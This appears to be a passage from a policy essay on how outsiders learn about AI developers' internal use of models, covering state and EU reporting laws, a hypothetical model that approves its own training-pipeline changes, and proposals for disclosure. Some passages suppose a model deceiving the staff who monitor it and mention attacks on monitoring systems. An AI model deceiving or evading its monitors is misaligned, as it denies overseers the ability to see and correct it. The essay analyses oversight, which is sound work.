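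On paper, METR's access at Anthropic is similar to the NRC's access at a nuclear plant, but Anthropic could end the arrangement, which a plant's owner can't do. Nuclear companies also pay for their own inspection, through fees that cover most of the NRC's costs. These fees threaten independence less than Anthropic's payments to Accenture do, because the law sets the fees and the owner can't choose a different inspector.

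Legal access doesn't guarantee that inspectors will find a problem. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, although Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors had been based there for years. Nuclear inspectors also have detailed engineering standards to apply, but a law giving inspectors access to AI developers would not give them an equivalent standard for how much human review is enough.

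Voluntary inspections don't cover developers that refuse them, and they don't guarantee that evaluators see the same things at each company. An evaluator who finds something alarming can tell the company and, within the agreed limits, the public, but can't order anyone to stop. Publicity is the evaluator's only way to put pressure on the company, and mandatory audits backed by a regulator would add others.

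Some ordinary firms are easier to inspect than a frontier developer. Britain's financial regulator can already demand an insurer's records and require an outside expert to review its work, so it doesn't have to negotiate for access to a claims department. But it would still have to think to ask which claims no person reads.

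## What the law obliges AI developers to report

Outside evaluators can work at Anthropic and OpenAI only because the companies let them in. Developers can't decline a legal duty to report, so outsiders could learn things from these reports that a company would rather keep private. California, New York and Illinois have passed reporting laws for frontier developers since September 2025, and the European Union has its own rules. The state laws cover models that a developer uses only internally, and the EU's rules probably do too. But reports on internal use mostly go to government offices in confidence, and they cover the risk of a catastrophe rather than who makes decisions.

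The three state laws share most of their wording. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, came first. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* followed in December 2025, and later amendments gave it the same thresholds as California's law, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The Illinois General Assembly passed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). All three laws apply to companies that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, but most duties fall only on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

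The laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon such as a biological one, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. If a team stops reading the code its agents write, the developer has to consider this only as a possible cause of such a disaster.

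### Three gaps in the rules

In January 2026 Kwon and Casper compared the EU's rules, SB 53, the RAISE Act and a federal bill, and found that internal models could escape oversight in three ways.

It is unclear which internal uses of a model the law covers. A model that writes and runs training code is doing the company's everyday work, but it is also helping to develop the next model, so a rule that exempts research might exempt it. California and New York require developers to review their safety measures before they use a model "extensively internally", but neither state defines the term. It could refer to how long staff use the model, how many systems it connects to, or how much the company relies on its output.

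Rules designed for products are built around assessing a finished version, but an internal model has no release date and may change every week. Suppose that each month a developer lets its model make another 5% of the changes to its training pipeline without human review. No single step looks important, but after a year the share is 60%. In California and New York, the developer decides when it has modified a model enough to owe a new disclosure. Under the EU's Code of Practice, which developers sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, new tools or more computing power can trigger an updated report. But the developer judges whether these changes have materially undermined its case that the model is safe.

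The federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights. But the department can't demand them if it doesn't know the model exists. The bill would also ban developers from deploying a model if they don't cooperate, but it defines deployment as giving access to somebody outside the company. A developer that never released its model could ignore the law for years, and the department would probably find out only from a whistleblower.

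Kwon and Casper suggest basing duties on what a model does, such as work the company depends on, whatever the company calls it. Regulators would find this hard to verify. They could more easily check whether a model had exceeded a limit on total computing power, but the amount a model uses may not reflect how dangerous its task is.

### What each law says about internal use

All three state laws explicitly cover internal use of models, although they define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. Developers have to publish a transparency report on a model only when they release it, but the law firm Wilson Sonsini reads all three laws as also requiring regular reports on internal use. California already has an online portal for these reports, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

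| | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework that covers internal use | Yes | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | Framework goes to the regulator |
| Regular report on internal use | Every three months, or on a schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on an agreed schedule | Every three months, or on an agreed schedule | When the developer judges that a change is material |
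| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days |
| How the regulator can check a report | No mechanism | No mechanism | Annual outside audit from 2028 | Can request more documents |

In all three states, the deadline falls to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Reports on internal use are exempt from the states' public records laws. California's law makes developers publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model, but not their assessments of internal use. A CNA explainer from September 2026 omits this distinction and describes the law as making companies disclose their risk assessments to the public. New York's office may pass the internal-use summaries to other government bodies. The equivalent clauses in California and Illinois mention incident reports but not these summaries, so even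 state legislators there might not see them.

New York and Illinois make it somewhat easier to know which companies to ask, because large developers there must file a statement with the state. New York will also publish a list of the developers that have filed. The statement must give the company's name, offices, main owners and contacts, but doesn't have to describe the company's models. The state office responsible in New York can add reporting requirements by regulation, so it could start asking about internal models without a new law.

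Kwon and Casper found no independent check on developers' reports in California or New York. Illinois will add one in 2028 by requiring each large developer to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must assess the company's internal controls. The developer pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* also explains. An auditor could find a developer in breach if it had promised to have people review its model's work and failed to do so, but not if it had never made that promise.

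The EU's position is harder to establish. The AI Act applies when a company puts an AI system into service, including "for own use". It exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper argue that this exemption doesn't cover work on commercial models. For general-purpose models, the duties start when a developer places the model on the market. According to an explanatory passage in the Act, a developer does this once it builds the model into a system and puts that system into service. On that reading, a model that runs a training pipeline would be covered even if nobody outside the company could use it.

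The developer would then owe the EU's AI Office a detailed report. Charnock and colleagues point out that this report must describe how the developer has used the model, "including its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". None of the state laws requires developers to disclose so directly what AI does inside a company. But Kwon and Casper say that the AI Office mainly receives a general description of the developer's safety procedures for purely internal systems, because the detailed report is due only when a model reaches the market. They note that the boundaries remain untested, so a developer could probably defend either reading.

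### A model that runs the training pipeline

Suppose a large developer has offices in San Francisco, New York, Chicago and Paris, where staff use a model it has never released. It has signed the EU's Code and sends its summaries to the states on the first day of each quarter. Engineers approve every change to the developer's training pipeline until the end of February 2027. From 1 March, the model makes most changes and approves them itself.

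| Where | What the developer must file | When | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | 1 April 2027, if it has made an assessment | Nothing |
| New York | The same | 1 April 2027 | The developer's name on a list |
| Illinois | The same | 1 April 2027 | Nothing from this filing |
| Illinois | Outside audit report | During 2028 or later | A redacted copy, within 30 days |
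| EU | Detailed model report, if internal use counts as placing the model on the market | 1 March 2027 | Nothing directly |

None of the states requires a filing on 1 March. Their offices could receive a summary a month later, a short lag compared with those in the incidents of 2026. But if the developer doesn't finish assessing the new arrangement until mid-April, the summary can wait until 1 July, 122 days after the change. The developer must summarise "any assessment", but the states give it a lot of freedom over when to make one.

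The summary might not mention that people had stopped approving changes. The laws don't list what it must contain, so a developer might write only that it had assessed internal use of its models and judged the catastrophic risk to be low. The developer can't make a materially misleading statement about that risk, but it could honestly believe the risk was low, and the office would still not know that approvals had stopped.

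The public is most likely to learn early of AI-driven change inside a developer through its safety framework, which California requires it to publish. If the framework promised that an engineer would approve every change, a developer that ended this practice would have to amend the framework or break the law. It would have 30 days after amending the framework to publish the new version and explain any material change. A developer whose framework promised only "appropriate oversight" would have nothing to amend. The requirement therefore gives developers a reason to promise little, although New York asks them to describe their practices "in detail".

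Releasing the model wouldn't necessarily reveal the change either. If the model went on sale in December 2027, the developer would have to publish the model's intended uses, any restrictions on those uses and a summary of its risk assessments. The published information wouldn't have to include what the model had been doing inside the company for the previous nine months, or how much of the work of building it an older model had done.

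The developer would have to report an incident sooner. Suppose that on 10 May it establishes that the model has been deceiving the staff who monitor it, in a way that materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. California, New York and Illinois all count this as a critical safety incident even if nobody has been hurt, unless it happened in a test designed to provoke it. The developer must tell New York and Illinois by 13 May and California by 25 May. The EU's deadline would fall between 12 and 25 May, depending on how serious the incident was. The public would have to wait for the states' next annual reports, due around 1 January 2028. These reports combine incidents and don't name the companies.

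Many harmful incidents would fall outside the definition of a critical safety incident, which, apart from this kind of deception, generally requires death, injury or a catastrophe. The breach of the Australian Medicare portal, which took 97 days to become public, would probably not have counted. The deadlines also start only when the developer discovers the incident or has good reason to believe it happened.

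In the timing model, a lag of one month leaves leverage at about 0.97, and waiting yields 17.4 compared with 10 for acting now. For the state offices, this supports waiting only if the summary shows whether the change is harmful and the office can act on it. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act gives the office that receives the summaries the power to stop a company from using a model. The attorney general can sue a developer that fails to report, misleads the state or breaks its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York, and Latham & Watkins give the same range for Illinois. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of that revenue.

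Customers and investors have to wait much longer. If the developer receives its first Illinois audit report on 30 June 2028 and publishes a redacted version 30 days later, customers and investors could learn about the change 17 months after it happened. Waiting would then yield about 10.2, almost the same as acting now, but only if the redacted version describes the change.

### What developers could disclose

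Charnock and colleagues try to fill in what the laws leave open by listing questions that developers should answer about the models they use internally.

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How the internal models differ from public ones, and what share of the company's internal use of AI goes to them |
| Use | Which tasks they do, how long they run without human steering, and what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews |
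| Safeguards | How the developer monitors them, and whether it has tested if they can fool the monitors |
| Governance | Who has access, which uses the developer prohibits, and how it updates its rules |

A developer's answer to the question about the training pipeline would reveal the change in the worked example. The developer might report that experts reviewed 100% of changes in one quarter and 30% in the next. These figures could still be misleading if engineers approved changes without understanding them, so Charnock and colleagues also ask how people carry out the reviews. They make this one of four priorities, along with the safeguards on internal models, how far those models' capabilities differ from those of public models, and which worrying behaviour the developer watches for and how it would respond.

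Developers would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changed significantly. In the example, this could bring the report forward from 1 April to about 1 March. But the developer would again have to decide what was significant. Charnock and colleagues mention one possible test, which is whether the change invalidates the developer's published argument that a model is safe. They acknowledge that frequent changes might lead companies to rush their reports.

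The need to protect trade secrets is a serious objection to the list. If a developer published how it divided its computing power, rivals could learn about a new training run long before the model came out. They might also speed up their own automated research if they saw the developer putting more computing power into it. Charnock and colleagues reply that the developer could publish rounded or delayed figures and give the details to regulators, or to evaluators who had signed confidentiality agreements. They add that developers already disclose more than this objection implies. Anthropic, for example, published test results for its Mythos model before releasing it, and reported that staff using the model were four times as productive on average.

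Security is a different problem, because a description of a monitoring system could help an attacker or a model evade it. Charnock and colleagues separate the methods that shape a model's behaviour from the safeguards that catch violations. A description of the methods generally reveals no specific weakness, but details of the safeguards should go only to trusted outsiders, who may be able to improve them. David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities.

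Charnock and colleagues' answer on reputation is less convincing. A developer may not want anybody to know that its oversight is weak, and a duty to report problems could discourage it from looking for them. They respond that confidential reviews make companies more open and that developers benefit from finding weaknesses early, but they accept that a regulator may still be alarmed by what it reads. They also haven't estimated what the reports would cost, though they expect most of the expense to come from setting up the process.

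Most of these replies make disclosure safer by restricting who receives it. Charnock and colleagues see little downside to disclosing the share of pipeline changes that experts review. But they suggest that a fuller measure that also tracks the defects found may belong in private reports, because it could reveal gaps in oversight. They would also let developers tell only trusted outsiders how much autonomy their models have. A regulator could then learn much more than it does under the state laws, while customers, investors and journalists might see only general summaries.

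### Employees who report

An employee could tell a regulator what a summary leaves out. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. They may report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate. If an employee sues and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

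The protection covers only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who works on the training pipeline would probably not qualify. California's general whistleblower law still protects her if she reports a violation, but letting a model approve its own changes may not be a violation. It would be one if the developer's published framework promised human approval, because the developer must follow its own framework. Specific promises in a framework therefore help employees as well as auditors.

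These provisions don't list journalists among the people an employee may tell, so they wouldn't cover the sources who spoke to Axios about unreleased models. Illinois also has whistleblower rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, and its law defines the staff they cover the same way California's does. The RAISE Act has no such rules. Kwon and Casper point out that any whistleblower law depends on employees who recognise a problem, understand that a regulator would care and accept the risk to their careers.

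### Federal rules and the White House framework

CNA reports that no federal law generally requires AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. Members of Congress have proposed several such laws. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act was introduced in September 2025 and went to the Senate's commerce committee. Another bill would make developers report a model's attempts to evade human oversight. A separate Senate proposal would let the commerce secretary ask companies for evidence that they were taking reasonable care to prevent harm. Congress had not created such a reporting duty by 16 September 2026, and Americans for Responsible Innovation was still calling for a disclosure requirement in October.

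The federal government tests some models by agreement with their developers. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that asked developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The White House had finished the framework for these tests by the beginning of August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, urged the White House to release it. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the test results or say which companies took part. OpenAI chose to say that it had submitted Astra.

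Publishing the framework would show what standards the government applies. It would reveal less about delegation, because the order ties the tests to a model's release. The model in the worked example could run the training pipeline for years without being released.

### Firms that use AI but don't build it

Most firms outside AI development have no comparable duty. An American insurer that buys an AI system to settle claims is not a frontier developer, so it does not have to send the states a summary of how it uses the system. If thieves steal customers' personal data, the insurer must usually tell the customers affected. If it is a listed company, it must disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that the attack matters to investors. These rules cover data and security failures, so they do not require the insurer to report that its staff have stopped reading claims.

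Under consumer law, the Federal Trade Commission can act against some companies for deceptive practices. It could pursue an online lender that told customers a person reviewed every application when nobody did. If the lender had said nothing about who reviewed applications, the commission would have no false claim to challenge.

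## The case for acting early and the case for waiting

In September 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most advanced AI models. He said the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". If change inside organisations leaves little evidence outside them, that standard could delay action for a long time. The main disagreement behind premise 4 is over how much evidence outsiders should need.

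### Why a demand for evidence can delay it

Casper and colleagues argue that a regulator who sets the standard of evidence too high will systematically neglect some risks, because the available evidence isn't a fair sample of what is happening. Companies choose what to disclose. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users, and Microsoft never published a report on why. Some effects are also harder to measure than others. Even a clean record may be little evidence of safety. The space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before the disaster of 1986. If every flight had carried a one-in-ten chance of disaster, there would still have been a 39% chance of nine safe flights in a row (0.9<sup>9</sup>).

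Their answer depends on the distinction between substantive rules, which limit what a company may do, and process rules, which limit how it does it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. For the insurer, a ban on settling claims without human review would be substantive, while a requirement to record how many claims no human reviewed would be a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules now, because otherwise the ignorance may never end.

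They propose fifteen process measures, such as reports on computing power, outside risk assessments and a register of frontier models, including those the developer doesn't plan to release. As of February 2025, before the American state laws, they count nine of the fifteen as fully adopted in the European Union and one in the United States.

Most of the measures require companies to keep written records. Lawyers commonly advise against this, because an engineer's written warning can lose a company a lawsuit. An insurer that measured how many valid claims its AI system refused would create evidence against itself, so it may be safer not to measure unless it has to. Companies therefore have a legal motive to remain ignorant, which in Dye's model lets them stay silent. If every insurer had to record the figure, a court could compare one insurer's record with its competitors'.

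One objection is that all this would burden developers. Casper and colleagues reply that the largest ones have already promised to do much of it. Another objection is that reports will lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues agree that this could happen, but only if the reports persuade policymakers, which they see as the purpose of evidence. That reply is less reassuring to a company that expects legislators to misread its figures.

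Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call the problem an "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly and evidence about its risks emerges slowly, so early action may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting may leave society exposed. The report recommends no policy, but it gives two reasons why evidence is scarce. Developers keep some of what they know to themselves, and some things nobody knows, because researchers can't reliably predict or explain what a model will do. A reporting duty helps only with what developers know, but that includes much of what outsiders want to learn about delegation. For example, finding out whether a person opened a claim takes no new science.

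### The case for holding back

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, argue for restraint in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change the economy slowly, as electricity did, because companies have to build products and reorganise their work before a new capability has much effect. Waiting is less dangerous if leverage also falls slowly. With a two-year lag, waiting is the better choice in the timing model once leverage takes more than about 2.7 years to halve. But one team can change quickly even if the whole economy doesn't. OpenAI's Codex team gave up most human review of its code within months, so slow economic change is a better reason for patience about insurance in general than about one insurer or one AI developer.

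Narayanan and Kapoor would also object to the timing model. Nobody has records of AI disasters comparable to the millions of accident records that insurers use to price car insurance, and experts' estimates of the risk often differ by orders of magnitude. They want governments to choose policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong. They add that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that some reasonable people reject.

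The most practical argument for waiting is that early rules can lock in the wrong categories. A law that labelled all of insurance "high-risk" would apply the same rules to software that reads scanned forms and software that refuses claims. A law that recognised only "automated" and "human" decisions could do more damage. Suppose two insurers use software to decide small claims. One has staff check a random tenth of them and switches the software off if errors rise, while the other checks nothing. If the law treated both as fully automated, the careful insurer would get no credit for its checks and might drop them.

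Government power is the main worry in their later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. In it, Kapoor and Narayanan describe three marks of an "extraordinary" intervention:

- It restricts an activity before anybody has shown that it does harm.
- It restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm.
- It bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency order.

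They expect such interventions to escalate. Other developers can match a new capability within months, so a government determined to keep it scarce would have to license models, restrict open ones and perhaps control where researchers may work. They cite encryption as a precedent. The US government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who released an encryption program. Courts and officials later undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

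They are mostly concerned with strangers who misuse AI, and their test gives a different answer when a company hands its own decisions to AI. A presidential order to withhold a model because criminals might misuse it would have all three marks. A law barring insurers from refusing claims without human review would have at most one, since the insurer itself would be responsible for any harm and a legislature would have passed the law. A reporting duty would arguably have none, since it would forbid nothing.

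Early rules may also protect large companies from smaller competitors. A reporting duty that cost $2 million a year would take 0.4% of revenue from a developer earning $500 million, but 40% from a start-up earning $5 million. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that frontier laws should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. That would exempt the start-up, and it would also suit internal deployment, because a duty on the company can apply before a model is released.

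Narayanan and Kapoor want to postpone restrictions but not the search for evidence. They call greater transparency "unconditionally helpful" and support whistleblower protection and compulsory reports of harmful events. The investor Martin Casado, whom Casper and colleagues quote, comes closer to postponing both. He would keep the existing rules until people understand what risks AI adds to those of ordinary software. Anyone who takes that position needs to explain who will supply this understanding if companies don't have to.

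### Proposals that begin with disclosure

In the month of the veto, Newsom asked three academics to prepare what became the California Report. In it, Bommasani and colleagues count predictions, simulations and historical comparisons as evidence alongside observed harm, so a legislature could act before anyone was hurt. They do not endorse a particular bill, but they recommend a "trust but verify" policy. Developers would publish information about their systems, and outside evaluators, whistleblowers and reports of harmful events would provide a check on it.

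Several of the same researchers had written in 2024 that "highly committal" policy should meet a high evidentiary standard, and Casper and colleagues criticised them for it. But Casper and colleagues don't ask for highly committal policy either, so the two groups disagree less than the criticism suggests. California passed SB 53 about three months after the report. The law provides no independent check on developers' reports, so outsiders have to rely more on trust than on verification.

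Ball and Kokotajlo had disagreed about SB 1047, but they published a joint proposal in TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). They reasoned that a public that doesn't know what companies are building could pass harmful laws or fail to pass necessary ones, so both supporters and opponents of regulation should want it to know more. They proposed that developers do four things:

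1. Tell the public when they first observe a major new capability, though not how they achieved it. A government institute could make the announcement without naming the company.
2. Publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow.
3. Publish their reasons for believing that their models, including internal ones, are safe. They could redact secrets, and no regulator would have to approve the document.
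4. Protect employees who report violations of the law or extreme risks.

If developers announced capabilities early, outsiders would learn about new models sooner. But each developer would use its own safety plan to decide which capabilities count as major, and nothing in the list requires it to disclose which decisions it has handed to a model. The published safety argument would come closest to disclosing this, if it relied on people reviewing the model's work.

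Ball and Kokotajlo thought either law or voluntary promises could achieve this. Companies' record of keeping voluntary promises soon got worse. In May 2025, Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing safety results, and that OpenAI had published no safety document for GPT-4.1.

### Promises with a trigger

Some developers have tried to avoid choosing between early action and waiting by making "if-then" commitments. A company names a dangerous capability and promises certain safeguards, or a pause, if one of its models reaches it. If the capability never arrives, the company gives up very little. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated frameworks of this type in 2025, with different thresholds and consequences for crossing them.

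It usually falls to the developer to notice that a model has crossed a threshold. Bengio and colleagues found no established way to validate a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable before it releases a model. An informed outsider can disagree with the developer, as METR did in judging that Anthropic's models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold.

Companies must also keep the promise when doing so puts them at a disadvantage. Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, told Transformer in 2025 that companies would probably break their safety policies, at least in spirit, if AI became highly risky within a few years. In February 2026 Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked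 a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic changed its policy openly rather than breaking it in secret, and outsiders knew about the change that month. But the new policy allows development to continue when rivals are close, which is when a developer is under most pressure to cut corners.

Companies sometimes stop without a pledge. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic put off the first stage of training its next model until at least January 2027 because of safety and security concerns. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) adds that no incident forced the delay and that smaller research projects continued. Outsiders can't rely on such decisions, because the company could have decided otherwise.

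A trigger in law would be harder to remove. It could also lead to an inspection instead of a ban, so a false alarm would do little damage. For example, a law might require an outside audit within 30 days if experts reviewed fewer than 80% of the changes to a developer's training pipeline in any quarter.

### Does silence count in the argument's favour?

A sceptic could object that nobody can refute the claim that change is happening out of sight, because its supporters could count both visible signs and a lack of them as evidence. Counting both is a mistake, as a short calculation shows.

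Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a company has handed a certain kind of decision to AI. If it has, there is an 80% chance that a given quarter passes without a visible sign. If it hasn't, the chance is 95%, because rumours and misunderstandings sometimes produce a false sign. After one quiet quarter, the probability that the company has made the change is

(0.2 × 0.8)/(0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 0.16/0.92 ≈ 17%.

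Silence is therefore weak evidence against the change. A visible sign would raise the probability of change to 50%, so the absence of a sign has to lower it. Silence can't be evidence for the change as long as a company that has changed nothing is at least as likely to be quiet as one that has changed.

| What the outsider observes | Probability of the change |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% |
| One quiet quarter | 17% |
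| Ten quiet quarters | 4% |
| A visible sign | 50% |
| An inspection that finds nothing | 3% |

The figure for ten quarters assumes that each quarter gives outsiders a new chance to notice the change. If the change leaves no trace outside the company, ten quiet quarters are no stronger evidence than one. The inspection in the table has a 90% chance of finding a real change and a 5% chance of reporting a false one. A single inspection that finds nothing is as strong as the evidence from about thirteen quiet quarters, even if the quarters are independent. The quality of the search also matters. Bengio and colleagues warn that an AI system's risk may still be high after testers find no faults, particularly if they had little access.

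A company that suddenly stops publishing a figure is a different case. The silence that alerted Flyorov to a secret bomb project was a similar break in an established pattern.

Outsiders could look for evidence that would refute the argument. If inspectors visited a random sample of companies and found that people still make the decisions, that would count against premise 1. If they found that AI had taken over many decisions but that the public had learned of it within weeks, that would count against premise 2. If regulators who stepped in late could usually still prevent most of the harm, premise 3 would be wrong. The sceptic's objection is fair against anyone who would dismiss all of these results.

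### From the premises to a policy

If premises 1 to 3 are true, outsiders will learn about the hidden change late, when they can do less about it, so they shouldn't simply wait for signs to reach them. But the premises don't show that the change is harmful, so they aren't enough to justify forbidding anything. A case for restriction also needs evidence that the change is likely to do serious harm, that a rule can pick out the harmful cases, and that the rule's benefits would outweigh its drawbacks.

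The case for collecting information early depends on fewer conditions than the case for acting early. Companies must have the relevant facts or be able to collect them, someone must be able to check what they report, and someone must be able to use it in time. Researchers who disagree about much else support collecting this information. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls on policymakers to establish "transparency and evidence-generating reporting infrastructure" for frontier developers.

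Early information is also worth having across a wide range of beliefs about the danger, which partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about invented probabilities. In the timing model, suppose a reporting duty costs 1 and cuts the lag from two years to six months. It does better than both immediate restriction and a two-year wait if the probability of harm is between about 3% and 35%, so two people whose estimates differ tenfold could both support it. Above that range, immediate restriction is better. It is also better at a lower probability if most of the harm could happen before the first report arrives.

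Requiring disclosure first and passing rules later may take too long. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* points out that almost three years passed between the launch of ChatGPT and California's fairly light disclosure law, while Amodei expected powerful AI within one or two years. If a reporting law took three years to pass and a restriction took another three, outsiders would have an eighth of their leverage left under the timing model. Legislators could avoid the second delay by putting both in one law and letting a regulator impose the restriction only if the reports showed specified problems.

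Companies can also fail to act on the information they have. Bengio and colleagues note that companies have too little reason to prevent harm that falls on other people, even once the evidence is clear. And the people who gather the information may not be free to share it. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that evaluators such as METR have to justify in advance every piece of information they want to publish. A law could instead make the company justify each omission.

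### The dispute in late 2026

Anthropic once took the information-first view, presenting disclosure in *The need for transparency in frontier AI* as a way for policymakers to find out whether they needed further rules. By June 2026 the company had changed its mind, describing transparency alone as "no longer sufficient" in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Amodei proposed technical tests for frontier models, based on how the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on developers to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up.

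President Trump rejected the CEOs' call for an AI slowdown within two days. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, he told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reports that he and his allies dismissed the warnings as overblown or self-serving. Garekar also found Congress divided and thought it unlikely to pass major safety legislation before a serious incident. If Garekar is right, the United States will wait for visible evidence even though it never decided that waiting was the better policy.

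The administration has refused to slow AI down, but it has asked for some oversight. On 3 December 2026 it met the six companies that had signed its voluntary accord. The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports. The agreed milestones don't include publishing what the auditors find.

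Politics may shift after the Democrats' victory in the November midterm elections. NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* cites a poll in which 73% of Americans said technology companies had done too little to prevent harm. But one executive interviewed for the article expected data centres already under construction to keep new models coming through 2028.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists them as risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace overall. The first three would mainly produce information, although UA.News reports that a regulator could also block a model that failed its tests. Developers would have to assess risks before each training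 run, before internal use and before release. Within hours of Amodei's essay, OpenAI's leaders proposed their own flexible limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Anthropic and OpenAI might both benefit from rules that held back their rivals, so their support doesn't by itself show that the rules are good.

Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that this doesn't go far enough. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try to negotiate a slowdown with China. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China would allow. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first. They disagree about how long safety research needs and how far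 it depends on an agreement with China. Knowing more about what happens inside American companies would settle only part of that disagreement.

Any speed limit would need better measurements than outsiders have now. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration was so uncertain that no regulator with the same evidence could have told whether Anthropic was breaking a legal cap of twice the earlier pace.
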